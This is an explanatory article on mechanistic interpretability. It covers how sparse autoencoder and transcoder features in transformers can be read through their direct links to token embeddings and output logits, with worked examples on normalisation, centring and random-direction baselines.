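# Reading sparse features through their direct links to input tokens and output logits

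## Sparse features, token embeddings and logits

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the network arrives at those probabilities. Much of this work now uses *sparse features*, which are the hidden units of a second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. One sparse feature might switch on at Polish surnames, while another might make words like "freezer" and "chilled" more likely. A feature consists of little more than two lists of numbers. One determines when the feature switches on, and the other determines what it then adds to the model's computation. The model also stores lists of numbers for every item in its vocabulary, so a researcher can multiply a feature's lists by these to get a ranking of words for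 that feature without running the model on any text. Researchers disagree about how much that ranking reveals about the feature.

### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They process text as *tokens*, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The *token embedding matrix*, $W_E$, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary (768 numbers each in GPT-2 small). The model first looks up the token at each position in the text and starts that position with the token's vector.

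After that, every layer only adds. It takes the running vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads $h$, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates, in slightly fuller notation, as

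$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Information moves between positions only through attention. A head first computes how much weight to place on each position up to the current one by comparing the current vector with the others. It then takes the vectors at the positions with high weight, multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues call this matrix the *OV circuit*. It determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and, unlike the attention weights, doesn't change with the text.

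The MLP works on one position at a time and has a wide middle layer of hidden units, or *neurons* (3,072 per MLP in GPT-2 small). Each neuron compares the stream with its own input vector and, depending on how well they match, adds some multiple of an output vector to the stream.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, $W_U$. This matrix also holds one vector $u_w$ per vocabulary token $w$. The dot product of $u_w$ with the final vector $x$ is that token's *logit*, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

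$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot x)}{\sum_{v} \exp(u_v \cdot x)}.$$

So a token becomes likely when the final vector points along its unembedding vector.

$W_E$ and $W_U$ have the same dimensions, up to a transpose, and some designs use a single matrix for both. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2 have such *tied embeddings*, while Meta's Llama-3.1 uses separate matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares Gemma-2 with Llama-3.1 to test how this difference affects features. A tied model uses the same vector as the initial representation of "ice" when the word appears in the text and as the direction that makes the model predict it, whereas in an untied model those two vectors can be unrelated.

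### Why features and not neurons

Individual neurons have mostly turned out to be a bad unit of study, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called *polysemantic*. The leading explanation is *superposition*, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents as the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. If features are assigned to these directions, the interference between them stays tolerable as long as few of the features occur in any one passage.

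Neurons may also become polysemantic without superposition. In a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues, a model with one on-off neuron faces four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model gets that case right and has to guess among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

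A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to pull the concepts apart after the fact. It is a wide network with one hidden layer that takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model and tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and there are many more features than dimensions in $x$. The training loss is the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation, so training favors rebuilding each vector from a few features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron MLP layer. Later SAEs often replace the ReLU with other functions that zero out weak activations, but the encoder and decoder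 are otherwise the same.

A *transcoder* uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP layer's *output* from that layer's input, while an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder can therefore replace part of the model's computation, which an SAE cannot do.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted a way to tell whether a connection between features on one input holds on others. Suppose a researcher has SAE features on both sides of an MLP and finds, on one sentence, that a Polish-surname feature before the MLP drives some feature after it. This experiment can't show whether an English-surname feature would do the same on another sentence, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish-surname feature fires, because the influence runs through thousands of neurons whose responses depend on everything else in the input. By contrast, the direct influence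 of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of two weight vectors. The dot product is *input-invariant*, meaning it is the same for every text.

This doesn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, by looking at the text on which each fired, without knowing which kind each one was. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of this size.

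### The reading side and the writing side

In these equations, each feature has two vectors. The *encoder vector* $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the feature fires when $f_{\text{enc}} \cdot x$ plus a bias is above zero. The *decoder vector* $f_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the network adds it to the output in proportion to the feature's activation. Researchers say that the feature *reads* along its encoder vector and *writes* along its decoder vector.

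Liu and Deng report that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned in Gemma-2's SAEs. One might expect this because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, but the equations don't require it. There is less reason to expect alignment in a transcoder, where the encoder vector applies before the MLP and the decoder vector after it.

The two sides can also differ in meaning. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. Together, these make sense as a feature for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Bricken and colleagues had already said that in a useful decomposition, researchers should be able to interpret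 both when a feature is active and what it does downstream, and the two accounts should agree.

### Naming features by example

In practice, most feature names are based on the inputs that activate the feature. In the procedure Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they collect a few passages, mostly those with the highest activations but also some with weaker ones. A person or, since there may be millions of features, a second language model then reads these *activating examples* and writes a short description of what they have in common.

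The result of this procedure depends on the text used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran it on BERT, a Google language model, with four collections of sentences. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer fired most strongly on people asking what a song means. On Wikipedia passages its top sentences were about dated historical events, and on novels they described characters pulling things out of coats and briefcases. Each list looked convincing by itself. Across 25 neurons, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for randomly drawn directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for random sets of sentences. A coherent list of examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular in the model.

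These were neurons in an older kind of model, and sparse training is meant to produce units with a single meaning, so the figure of 2.5 shouldn't apply unchanged to sparse features. The results still depend on the sample, though. If no input in the collection activates a feature, the procedure has nothing to summarise, and researchers label the feature "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found inputs that activated some of these features.

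The other problem is that activating examples, even with unlimited text, show when a feature fires but not what happens in the model as a result. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it. A summary of its activating examples would have to approximate everything the model computes up to that point, while its effect on the output can be described in a phrase. Descriptions that look fine can also fail to capture effects on the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Huang and others found that neurons with automatically generated names lacked causal influence on the concepts in those names.

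Researchers can test a feature's effects by switching it off or turning it up and watching the output. This requires further runs of the model for every feature, while reading the weights requires only a matrix multiplication.

### From the logit lens to weights as words

The idea of translating a model's internal states into vocabulary is older than sparse features. Its best-known early form is the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The unembedding matrix is normally applied after the last layer, but the residual stream has the same dimensions at every layer, so one can apply the matrix at any of them and see which tokens score highest. The results often made sense in GPT-2, where rough predictions of the next token appeared by the middle layers and later layers refined them. The intermediate vectors looked much more like predictions of the next token than like the current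 token, which is an early hint that a feature's links to input tokens may be harder to read in the upper layers.

The logit lens still needs a text, because it translates activations. Elhage and colleagues took the step to weights alone, for very small transformers that have attention layers and no MLPs. A model with no layers at all just embeds a token and unembeds it, so its logits are the entries of $W_U W_E$, a table of which token tends to follow which. Every transformer contains this *direct path*, and it seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama". With one attention layer the model is a product of matrices, and multiplying out the product turns it into a sum:

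$$W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left( W_U\, W_{OV}^h\, W_E \right).$$

Here $A^h$ is the attention weights of head $h$, and $\otimes$ means that these weights act across positions while the bracket acts on each vector. The bracket is a table, independent of any input text, that shows which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. Elhage and colleagues call this method *path expansion*. It let them see from the weights that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copy, raising the probability of whatever token they attend to. It also exposed mistakes, because a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

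The method did not cover MLPs, which its inventors called a major weakness. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) analysed MLPs one neuron at a time in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If one ignores later layers and normalisation, a neuron's effect on a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the token's embedding. Only the activation varies with the text, and Geva and colleagues call the fixed dot product a static score. They ranked the vocabulary by this score for ten random neurons per layer and had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens. The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The students could match 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, trained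 on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%.

That is clearly better than chance, but it leaves most of the GPT-2 tokens unaccounted for. Geva and colleagues think the students missed patterns, because tokens are hard to judge without context. The size of the unit projected evidently matters a good deal too, since they found the output of a whole MLP layer less readable than its parts. Setting aside function words and punctuation, only 12% of the layer output's top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a concept.

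In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the reading to all the weights, including the input vectors of MLP neurons, which determine when a neuron fires. They worked mainly with GPT-2, which uses the same embedding matrix for input tokens and output logits, so one matrix can translate both input and output vectors into tokens.

Sparse features fit into this scheme without any change to the mathematics. The encoder vector takes the place of a neuron's input vector, the decoder vector that of its output vector, and if polysemantic neurons were what blurred the earlier word lists, the lists ought to get sharper. Some do. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of a transcoder feature in GPT-2 small with all the token embeddings, and the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They read it as a feature for mostly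 Polish surnames. ("Chenko" is Ukrainian and "oglu" Turkish, so the label rounds things off a little.)

That feature is in the first layer, where only one round of attention separates it from the embeddings. A feature twenty layers up reads a residual stream that every earlier layer has added to. When a feature near the bottom writes to the stream, any later layer may react to its output before it reaches the unembedding. One can still multiply out the links to tokens in these cases, and apart from normalisation they describe the direct path correctly. Researchers disagree about how much one can learn about a feature from those fixed links.

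## How the two token profiles are computed

Both links are dot products. Because a transformer's layers only add to the residual stream, the stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products with its parts. We can therefore compute how much each part contributes to a feature's activation or a token's logit, and keep only the part that comes directly from the weights.

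### From the encoder vector to input tokens

Take a transcoder feature in some layer and leave normalisation aside for the moment. When the feature reads the stream at position $t$, the vector there is

$$x = e_w + p_t + \sum_j y_j,$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of the token $w$ at that position, $p_t$ is a vector for the position itself (in models that add one), and the $y_j$ are the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs that have already run. The feature's activation is $\text{ReLU}(f_{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b)$. While the feature is on, the ReLU changes nothing, so the activation splits into separate contributions:

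$$z = f_{\text{enc}} \cdot e_w + f_{\text{enc}} \cdot p_t + \sum_j f_{\text{enc}} \cdot y_j + b.$$

The first term is the token's *de-embedding score*. It depends only on the token and the feature. Dropping the $y_j$ terms is the main approximation, because they contain everything the earlier layers have added from context.

Dunefsky and colleagues score the whole vocabulary at once by computing $W_E^\top f_{\text{enc}}$, which has one entry per token. They call it the feature's de-embedding vector. Their GPT-2 small transcoders have 32 features for each of the model's 768 dimensions, or 24,576 per layer, so a single matrix product gives about 1.2 billion scores for each layer.

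The derivation works only if the embedding is one of the terms the encoder reads. This holds for transcoders and for SAEs that rebuild the residual stream, such as the ones Liu and Deng study. It doesn't hold for SAEs that rebuild the *output* of an MLP, such as those Dunefsky and colleagues trained for their comparison of sparsity and accuracy, because that output is one of the $y_j$ and doesn't include the embedding. A researcher can still multiply such an encoder by $W_E$, but the result doesn't measure a direct path in the model.

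### From the decoder vector to output tokens

The output side starts from the last residual vector, just before the unembedding. At the layer where an SAE sits, the stream equals the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, $\varepsilon$. Later layers then add their own outputs $y_j$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = \sum_i z_i f_{\text{dec},i} + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} y_j.$$

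The dot product of the residual stream with a token's unembedding vector $u_w$ gives that token's logit, and feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(u_w \cdot f_{\text{dec},i})$ to it. The factor in parentheses is the *logit weight*. The same argument applies to a transcoder, except that its decoder vectors add up to one MLP's output rather than the whole residual stream. If the SAE works on the hidden neurons inside an MLP, its decoder vectors are patterns of neuron activity, and we have to multiply them by the MLP's output matrix before taking the dot product with $u_w$.

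The vector of logit weights for all tokens is $W_U f_{\text{dec}}$. EleutherAI, which uses these weights in its pipeline for describing features, points out that this amounts to applying the logit lens to the decoder vector. *Query Lens*, a method from 2026, keeps the same pairing of encoders with inputs and decoders with outputs, but also counts some effects that pass through other layers.

A de-embedding score is an amount of activation, and one can compare it directly with the bias. A logit weight is the change in a token's logit per unit of activation, so it has no effect until the feature fires.

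### A feature in three dimensions

Suppose a feature in a made-up three-dimensional model has the encoder vector $(2, -1, 0)$ and bias $-1.5$. For the token " Kowalski" (including the leading space), the score is $2 \times 1.0 + (-1) \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 0.2 = 2.5$.

| Input token | Embedding | De-embedding score | Score plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Kowalski" | (1.0, −0.5, 0.2) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
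| " Smith" | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| ";" | (−0.3, 0.4, 1.0) | −1.0 | −2.5 |

Only " Kowalski" would activate the feature by itself. The positive score of " Smith" means that it pushes the feature towards activating, but the rest of the stream would have to add more than 0.5 for the feature to activate. A token can therefore rank second in the vocabulary and still need context to activate the feature.

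Let the decoder vector be $(0, 1, 2)$. This model doesn't tie its embeddings, so the semicolon has a different vector on the output side.

| Output token | Unembedding | Logit weight | Logit change at activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " said" | (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 2.3 | +6.9 |
| " Poland" | (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| ";" | (0.0, −0.6, 0.1) | −0.4 | −1.2 |

When the activation on " Kowalski" is 3, the embedding and the bias contribute 1.0, and the other 2.0 has to come from earlier layers, perhaps because an attention head has copied information from a first name.

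The logit changes are easiest to read as changes in odds. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \exp\left(u_A \cdot x_{\text{final}} - u_B \cdot x_{\text{final}}\right).$$

At activation 3, the feature raises the logit of " said" relative to " Poland" by $3 \times (2.3 - 0.8) = 4.5$, which multiplies the odds of " said" over " Poland" by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90. At activation 1, the factor would be only $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. Tripling the activation cubes the factor because the effect on the logits is proportional to activation, which makes the effect on the odds exponential. This is one reason to care more about a feature's strong activations than its weak ones.

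A factor of 90 doesn't guarantee that " said" ends up more likely than " Poland". If the rest of the model had already made " Poland" 148 times as likely as " said" (a logit gap of 5), " Poland" would still be about 1.6 times as likely afterwards. The logit weights describe how the feature changes the logits, so the final probabilities also depend on what the logits were before that change.

### Normalisation

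The example left out a step. Transformers normalise the residual vector each time a layer reads it and once more before the unembedding. In GPT-2 the operation is LayerNorm:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by $\sigma$, the root mean square of what remains, multiplies each entry by a learned gain in $g$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$. *Further Comments*, developer's notes for a software library for inspecting transformers, shows that every step except the division is easy to handle. One can merge the gains and biases into the next weight matrix without changing what the model computes. Subtracting the mean only removes one fixed direction, which the model never uses. The division isn't linear, since doubling the input leaves the output the same.

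On the output side, merging (or *folding*) the gains means replacing each $u_w$ with $\tilde{u}_w$, which one gets by multiplying $u_w$ entry by entry with $g$ and then subtracting the mean of the resulting entries. The logit becomes

$$u_w \cdot \text{LN}(x) = \frac{\tilde{u}_w \cdot x}{\sigma} + u_w \cdot \beta,$$

and the feature's direct contribution to it is $z\,(\tilde{u}_w \cdot f_{\text{dec}})/\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is positive and is the same for every token in the vocabulary, because it belongs to the position in the text. It changes the size of the scores from one text to the next but can't reorder them. In the three-dimensional example, $\sigma = 3$ would shrink the gap of 4.5 to 1.5 and the factor of 90 to 4.5, and " said" would still be on top.

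The gains can reorder them, so it matters that a researcher folds them in. Take a decoder vector $(1, 1)$ and two tokens with unembeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$. Without gains the scores are 1 and 0.9. With gains of 0.5 and 1 they are 0.5 and 0.9, and the second token leads. (These two-dimensional numbers leave out the subtraction of the mean.)

Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use RMSNorm, which has gains but does not subtract the mean or add a bias. The TransformerLens reference page, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, therefore gives instructions to switch off the centring and bias steps when folding RMSNorm.

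Whether the input side needs the same treatment depends on which vectors the encoder was trained on. An SAE on the residual stream takes the raw stream as input, without normalisation, and Liu and Deng multiply the embedding and the encoder vector directly. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the MLP's input after LayerNorm. If those training vectors include the LayerNorm gains, one has to fold the gains into the encoder vector before comparing it with raw embeddings. If the researcher had already moved the gains into the MLP's weights, the encoder was trained on vectors without them, and folding them in would be a mistake. In either case, one should subtract the mean of each embedding's entries, as LayerNorm does. Otherwise a direction that LayerNorm removes from the transcoder's input can add to some tokens' scores and not to others.

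Dividing by $\sigma$ still can't change the order of the input tokens. Unlike on the output side, though, it can change whether a token fires the feature, because the encoder's bias stays fixed while the scores shrink or grow. If the example feature read a normalised stream with $\sigma = 2$, the score of " Kowalski" would fall to 1.25, below the 1.5 it needs, and no token would fire the feature alone. For circuits on a particular text, Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the scaling from the lengths of the activation vector before and after LayerNorm. This requires running the model and isn't needed to rank tokens.

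On the output side, Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to each decoder vector by itself, as though it were the entire residual stream. With RMSNorm, this shortcut gives exactly the right token order for each feature. It discards the decoder vector's length, however, so two features that write vectors of different lengths in the same direction get identical scores. In a model with LayerNorm biases, the shortcut would distort the profiles by adding the same list of numbers, $u_w \cdot \beta$, to each one.

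To check their shortcuts of this kind, Liu and Deng compared normalised and unnormalised scores for 128 attention heads across eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.99. These correlations are for rankings of features by how they take part in attention, not for the order of tokens within a feature, which for RMSNorm follows from the algebra.

Treating $\sigma$ as a constant is only an approximation even on the direct path, because removing a feature changes the length of the residual vector and therefore $\sigma$. *Further Comments* recommends ignoring this change in most cases, but considering it when the component under study makes up a good fraction of the vector's length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares two measures of each attention head's direct contribution to the logits in GPT-2 small. One keeps the original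 normalisation, and the other recomputes it for the modified residual vector. The two measures differ in the ordinary model but agree in a version without LayerNorm.

*Entropy neurons*, which the same post discusses, seem to work mainly through this effect. They write along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing, so their logit weights are close to zero for every token. But they make the residual vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger $\sigma$ and all the logits shrink together. If the logits halve, odds of 100 to 1 become odds of 10 to 1. A sparse feature that did this would have an empty token profile but still affect how confident the model is.

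Normalisation also makes a feature's input and output profiles differ in a model with tied embeddings, because the final gains are folded into the output profile but not into the input profile for a residual-stream SAE. The encoder and decoder vectors differ too. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between them, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings aren't tied, the similarity is well below the Gemma values at every depth.

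### The arbitrary zero of the logits

The sign of a feature's logit weight doesn't by itself show whether the feature promotes or suppresses a token, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. TransformerLens by default subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, which sets the average logit weight of each feature to zero. This changes the logits but not the log-probabilities, and it prevents a component that raises every logit equally from looking important.

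If the example's three output tokens were the whole vocabulary, their average weight would be 0.9. Centring subtracts this average from each weight, which leaves " said" with 1.4, " Poland" with −0.1 and the semicolon with −1.3. " Poland" has gone from promoted to very slightly suppressed, although the model and the tokens' ranking are unchanged.

Even the centred sign is only a guide. Along the direct path, and with $\sigma$ fixed at 1, the rate at which a token's log-probability changes with the feature's activation is

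$$\frac{d \log p(w)}{dz} = s_w - \sum_v p(v)\, s_v,$$

where $s_w$ is the token's logit weight. A token gains probability only if its weight is above the average weight of the tokens the model currently expects. Centring uses a plain average over the vocabulary, in which a Thai syllable counts as much as "the". When the model is already nearly certain of " said", the average that matters is close to 2.3, and the feature lowers the probability of " Poland" and of anything else with a smaller weight.

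Subtracting a constant from all the de-embedding scores would change which tokens appear able to fire the feature, because the encoder's bias sets the threshold for firing.

### Long vectors, shared directions and unused tokens

A dot product can be large because two vectors point the same way or because one of them is long. Suppose the example vocabulary had another output token, with the unembedding $(4, 1, 1)$. Most of that vector lies along the first dimension, which the feature doesn't write to, but the token's logit weight is still 3.0, so it would rank above " said" at the top of the list. A token with such a long unembedding appears near the top of many features' lists and near the bottom of many others.

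The usual remedy is to divide by the vectors' lengths and rank tokens by cosine similarity. This puts " said" at 0.99, " Poland" at 0.66 and the long token at 0.32, which looks much more sensible and is a reasonable basis for naming the feature. Dot products are still the right choice for predicting the feature's effect on the output, because the model uses them, and each unit of activation raises the long token's logit by 3.0.

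Token vectors may also share a common component, so we can write each one as $m + d_w$, where $m$ is the average over the vocabulary. The average doesn't affect a ranking by dot product, because it adds the same amount, $f \cdot m$, to every token's score. It does distort a ranking by cosine similarity, which divides that amount by a different length for each token. If $f \cdot m$ is large and positive, short vectors rise to the top just because they are short, and if it's negative, long ones do. It is therefore better to subtract the average before computing cosine similarities. The resulting ranking shows what distinguishes tokens from one another along the feature's direction, which is usually what people want when naming a feature, but it no longer shows how much of the feature's activation a token supplies.

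Some tokens barely occur in the training text, because the vocabulary is built by a separate procedure that counts character sequences. In an untied model, the input embedding of such a token gets almost no updates and stays close to its random starting value, so its de-embedding scores are mostly noise. Its unembedding vector does get updated. At every training position where another token is correct, the update pushes $u_w$ away from the current final vector by an amount proportional to $p(w)$, and a token that is never correct gets only these pushes. The unembedding vectors of unused tokens therefore drift in much the same direction, away from the typical final vector, and a feature whose decoder happens to point that way will list these tokens together at the top. This grouping is a by-product of training but can be mistaken for a discovery about strange strings, so researchers often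 drop these tokens from the vocabulary before ranking.

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector $p_t$ to each token embedding, so the term $f_{\text{enc}} \cdot p_t$ in the first derivation gives each feature a different bias at each position. This bias leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged but affects how many of them can activate the feature. If some position contributed 0.6 to the example feature, " Smith" would reach $1.0 + 0.6 - 1.5 = 0.1$ and activate it.

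For most features this is probably a small correction. EleutherAI searched GPT-2's SAE features for ones whose activation depends on absolute position and found that they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer, with more in the early layers. A token profile would not show what those few features respond to. Llama and Gemma use rotary embeddings, which add position information only where attention compares tokens. In those models $p_t$ is zero, and position affects a feature only through attention.

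### The top tokens of a random direction

Any direction, even a meaningless one, has ten highest-ranked tokens, so a feature's list needs a baseline, and a random direction can provide one. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given token vector averages zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. If the 50,257 token vectors were unrelated to each other, the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 and the tenth best about 0.13, so no token would stand out. Ranking by dot product would also favour tokens with long vectors. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) characterises a feature by the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its logit weights, which can also be compared with the values for a random direction.

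Real token vectors, however, are related. Forms such as "cold", " Cold" and " COLD" tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction that comes close to one of them comes close to the others too. A random list is therefore likely to contain a few small families of words, and a reader looking for a theme may well find one. The students who read vocabulary lists for Geva and colleagues matched some tokens to concepts even when the vectors were random. Three related words out of ten are therefore weak evidence that a feature has a meaning. A random direction would be unlikely to produce ten forms of one word with scores far above the eleventh token's.

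## The view that a feature can be understood from weights alone

Some researchers treat a token profile as a standalone account of a feature, one they can read without any text that activates the feature. Liu and Deng say their framework needs no activation data, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats the 20 tokens a feature promotes most as a faithful explanation of its role. Dunefsky and colleagues make the fullest argument for relying on weights, and they tested it by trying to work out what features respond to without looking at the text.

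Part of the argument is about what activating examples leave out. They cover only the text that somebody ran through the model. Of the 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and 292 more fired on fewer than one in a million. There is little or nothing to read for these features, yet each has a decoder vector and therefore a logit weight for every token. (A complete list needn't be a meaningful one. The team suspects that the very rare features are by-products of SAE training.)

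Examples also invite confirmation bias. Once a reader has found a theme in the first few passages, they may see it in the rest even if it isn't there. The annotators who agreed on patterns for random directions in BERT show how easily this happens. A researcher who starts from the weights can commit to a guess before reading any passages. But readers can also imagine themes in word lists, so this argument supports blinding more than it supports using weights.

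A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues gives a better reason to look at weights. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a trained model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token such as "span" or "nature". The team then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a description of each feature and use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the original, because single-token features are easy to describe. But when Claude had to predict which tokens a feature promotes, it did no better than chance on the shuffled model. So a feature's activating examples can be easy to describe just because the text has regularities. A coherent set of logit weights is less likely to arise by chance, since SAE training uses the activations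 but not the matrices that turn them into logits.

Analysis from weights is also input-invariant, meaning its results hold for any text. If the dot product linking two transcoder features is zero, the earlier feature never directly drives the later one. Experiments on sample sentences can't establish this, no matter how many sentences they use. De-embedding scores have the same advantage, so the Polish-surname feature's list also ranks surname endings that never appeared in any sample.

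However, the guarantee covers the link between features, not their activations. A large dot product has no effect if the earlier feature is never active where the later one could fire, and measuring how often that happens requires running the model on text. The guarantee also covers only direct links, so the case for reading features from weights is strongest where there are no others.

### Where the direct path is complete

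When no layer comes after a feature, it affects the output only through its direct path to the logits. The small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied has one attention layer followed by one MLP. Their SAE is trained on the MLP's neurons, so the logit weights describe a feature's whole effect, apart from the scaling in the final normalisation. The same is true of features in the last MLP of a model of any size.

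One feature in this model fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Most of the feature's logit weights are close to zero. A much smaller cluster of large positive weights corresponds to Arabic characters and fragments of them (the tokenizer splits many Arabic letters into two pieces). Someone with only the weights would probably have named this feature correctly.

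Even with no later layers, logit weights can overstate a feature's effect, for example when its activations are small or when other parts of the model already make the promoted tokens very unlikely. The team therefore set the Arabic feature to zero throughout whole passages and compared the model's predictions with and without it. Without the feature, the model was worse at predicting Arabic text and improved only on punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

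Logit weights and activations also matched for a Hebrew feature and for one that fires on DNA sequences, whose top tokens are strings like "AGT" and "GCC". For a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the promoted tokens don't form such a separate cluster. This makes sense because a fragment like "fr" is plausible base64 but also a common abbreviation for French, so a model that promoted it strongly would make worse predictions in other text. The team chose all four features because they are easy to check, so the results show that such matches are possible but not how common they are.

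Weights can also distinguish features whose activating examples look alike. The larger SAEs trained on this model contain many features that fire on the word "the", each in a different kind of text. A broad one for mathematical prose promotes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Because the highlighted token is always "the", readers of the examples have to infer the difference from the surrounding text, whereas the promoted tokens show it in a few words.

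Three features in the main SAE fire on base64 strings, and comparing their weights explains how two of them differ but not what the third is for. The first two promote nearly the same tokens, except that one has much lower weights for digits. That one fires on single digits. The tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so the token after a single digit can't be another digit. The third feature also promotes plausible base64, and the researchers discovered its purpose only by decoding its activating examples, which contained ordinary text in encoded form.

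Bricken and colleagues tested more generally whether activations and logit weights agree. They gave Claude its own description of each feature along with 100 tokens, and asked which tokens could plausibly follow when the feature fires. Half the tokens were random, and half came from roughly places 11 to 60 on the feature's list of promoted tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This is decent agreement, but Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description, so some of its success may come from the next fifty tokens resembling those ten, rather than from activations and logit weights matching.

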